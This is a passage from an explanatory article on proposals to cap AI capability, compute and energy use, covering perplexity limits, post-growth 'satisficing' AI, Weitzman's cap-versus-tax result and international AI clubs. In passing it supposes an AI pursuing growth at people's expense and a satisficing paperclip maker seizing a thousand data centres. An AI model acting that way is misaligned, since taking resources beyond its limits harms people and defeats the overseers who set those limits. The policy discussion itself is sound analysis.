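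NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI regards perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as its closest approximation of a model's IQ. A limit on perplexity could push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. This training can improve a model's performance on long tasks without improving its text prediction, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became much more capable. Lifland sees more promise in capping the compute that companies use for AI research than in Amodei's proposal to block models that pass a capability threshold without comparable progress on safety.

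Even a perfect measure would not end growth. Altman says the limits can rise as safety measures improve and human abilities grow, so they would slow growth in capability rather than stop it. They also apply to how capable a model is, not to how many copies of it run, so a company at the limit could still fill new data centres with copies of its existing models.

### Enough instead of the maximum

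Other proposals try to limit resource use itself. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI built in an economy devoted to endless growth is likely to pursue growth at people's expense. They draw on post-growth economics, which rejects higher gross domestic product as a goal for wealthy countries. Its supporters argue that output is closely tied to energy and material use, and that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met.

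O'Neill and colleagues want AI to satisfice instead of maximising. Their version is stricter than stopping at a good-enough result, because the system has to meet several thresholds at once and can't make up for a shortfall on one with a surplus on another. Some thresholds are minimums for needs such as health and education, while others are maximums for environmental damage. The maximums partly address the problem of the satisficing paperclip maker that seizes a thousand data centres, because its plan would break the resource limits. Designers would still have to describe those limits without loopholes and get the AI to adopt them.

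They also propose caps on data centres' energy use, "compute budgets", and taxes on environmental damage. To weaken the race between companies, they would turn the main AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits, or develop AI through an international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Unlike efficiency standards, a cap prevents the rebound effect from raising total energy use. But if it covers only electricity, companies can keep competing to do more with the same supply.

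Many economists would object that growth is the wrong thing to limit. If the harm comes from pollution, governments can tax or cap pollution and let output grow wherever it does no damage. Britain's greenhouse-gas emissions have roughly halved since 1990 while its economy has grown by more than two thirds, although some of its industry moved abroad. A cap on compute would also block uses that save energy elsewhere or speed up medical research. Extra income may also matter more than post-growth writers think. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found in 2013 that life satisfaction kept rising with income, with no clear point at which it levelled off, though each extra dollar added less.

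These objections are weaker if the damage gets much worse past some threshold. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that, when regulators are unsure what it will cost to cut pollution, a cap works better than a tax if the damage from each extra unit rises more steeply than the cost of cutting each extra unit, and a tax works better if the reverse is true. A cap might therefore suit a risk such as losing control of AI, if compute is a good guide to that risk, while a tax may suit the ordinary pollution from a power plant.

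### Countries that do not join

Caps work poorly if much of the world ignores them. Suppose countries with 60% of the electricity use of AI-focused data centres freeze it at today's level, while use in the rest grows by 50% a year, as the world total did in 2025. The other countries' use matches the members' after one year. After five, the members' share has fallen to about 16%, and the world total has risen 3.6-fold instead of 7.6-fold. The cap saves a great deal of electricity, but most of the industry ends up in countries that never agreed to it. If companies respond by moving their planned data centres abroad, the cap saves even less.

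The members could try to make staying out less attractive. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries which limit their emissions form a club and charge tariffs on imports from everyone else. An AI club could do the same, or refuse to sell outsiders the equipment they need. Nearly all the machines that print the most advanced chips come from one Dutch company, ASML, so a few governments have unusual power over who can expand. Withholding the machines would slow outsiders down for a time, but it would also give them a strong reason to build their own.
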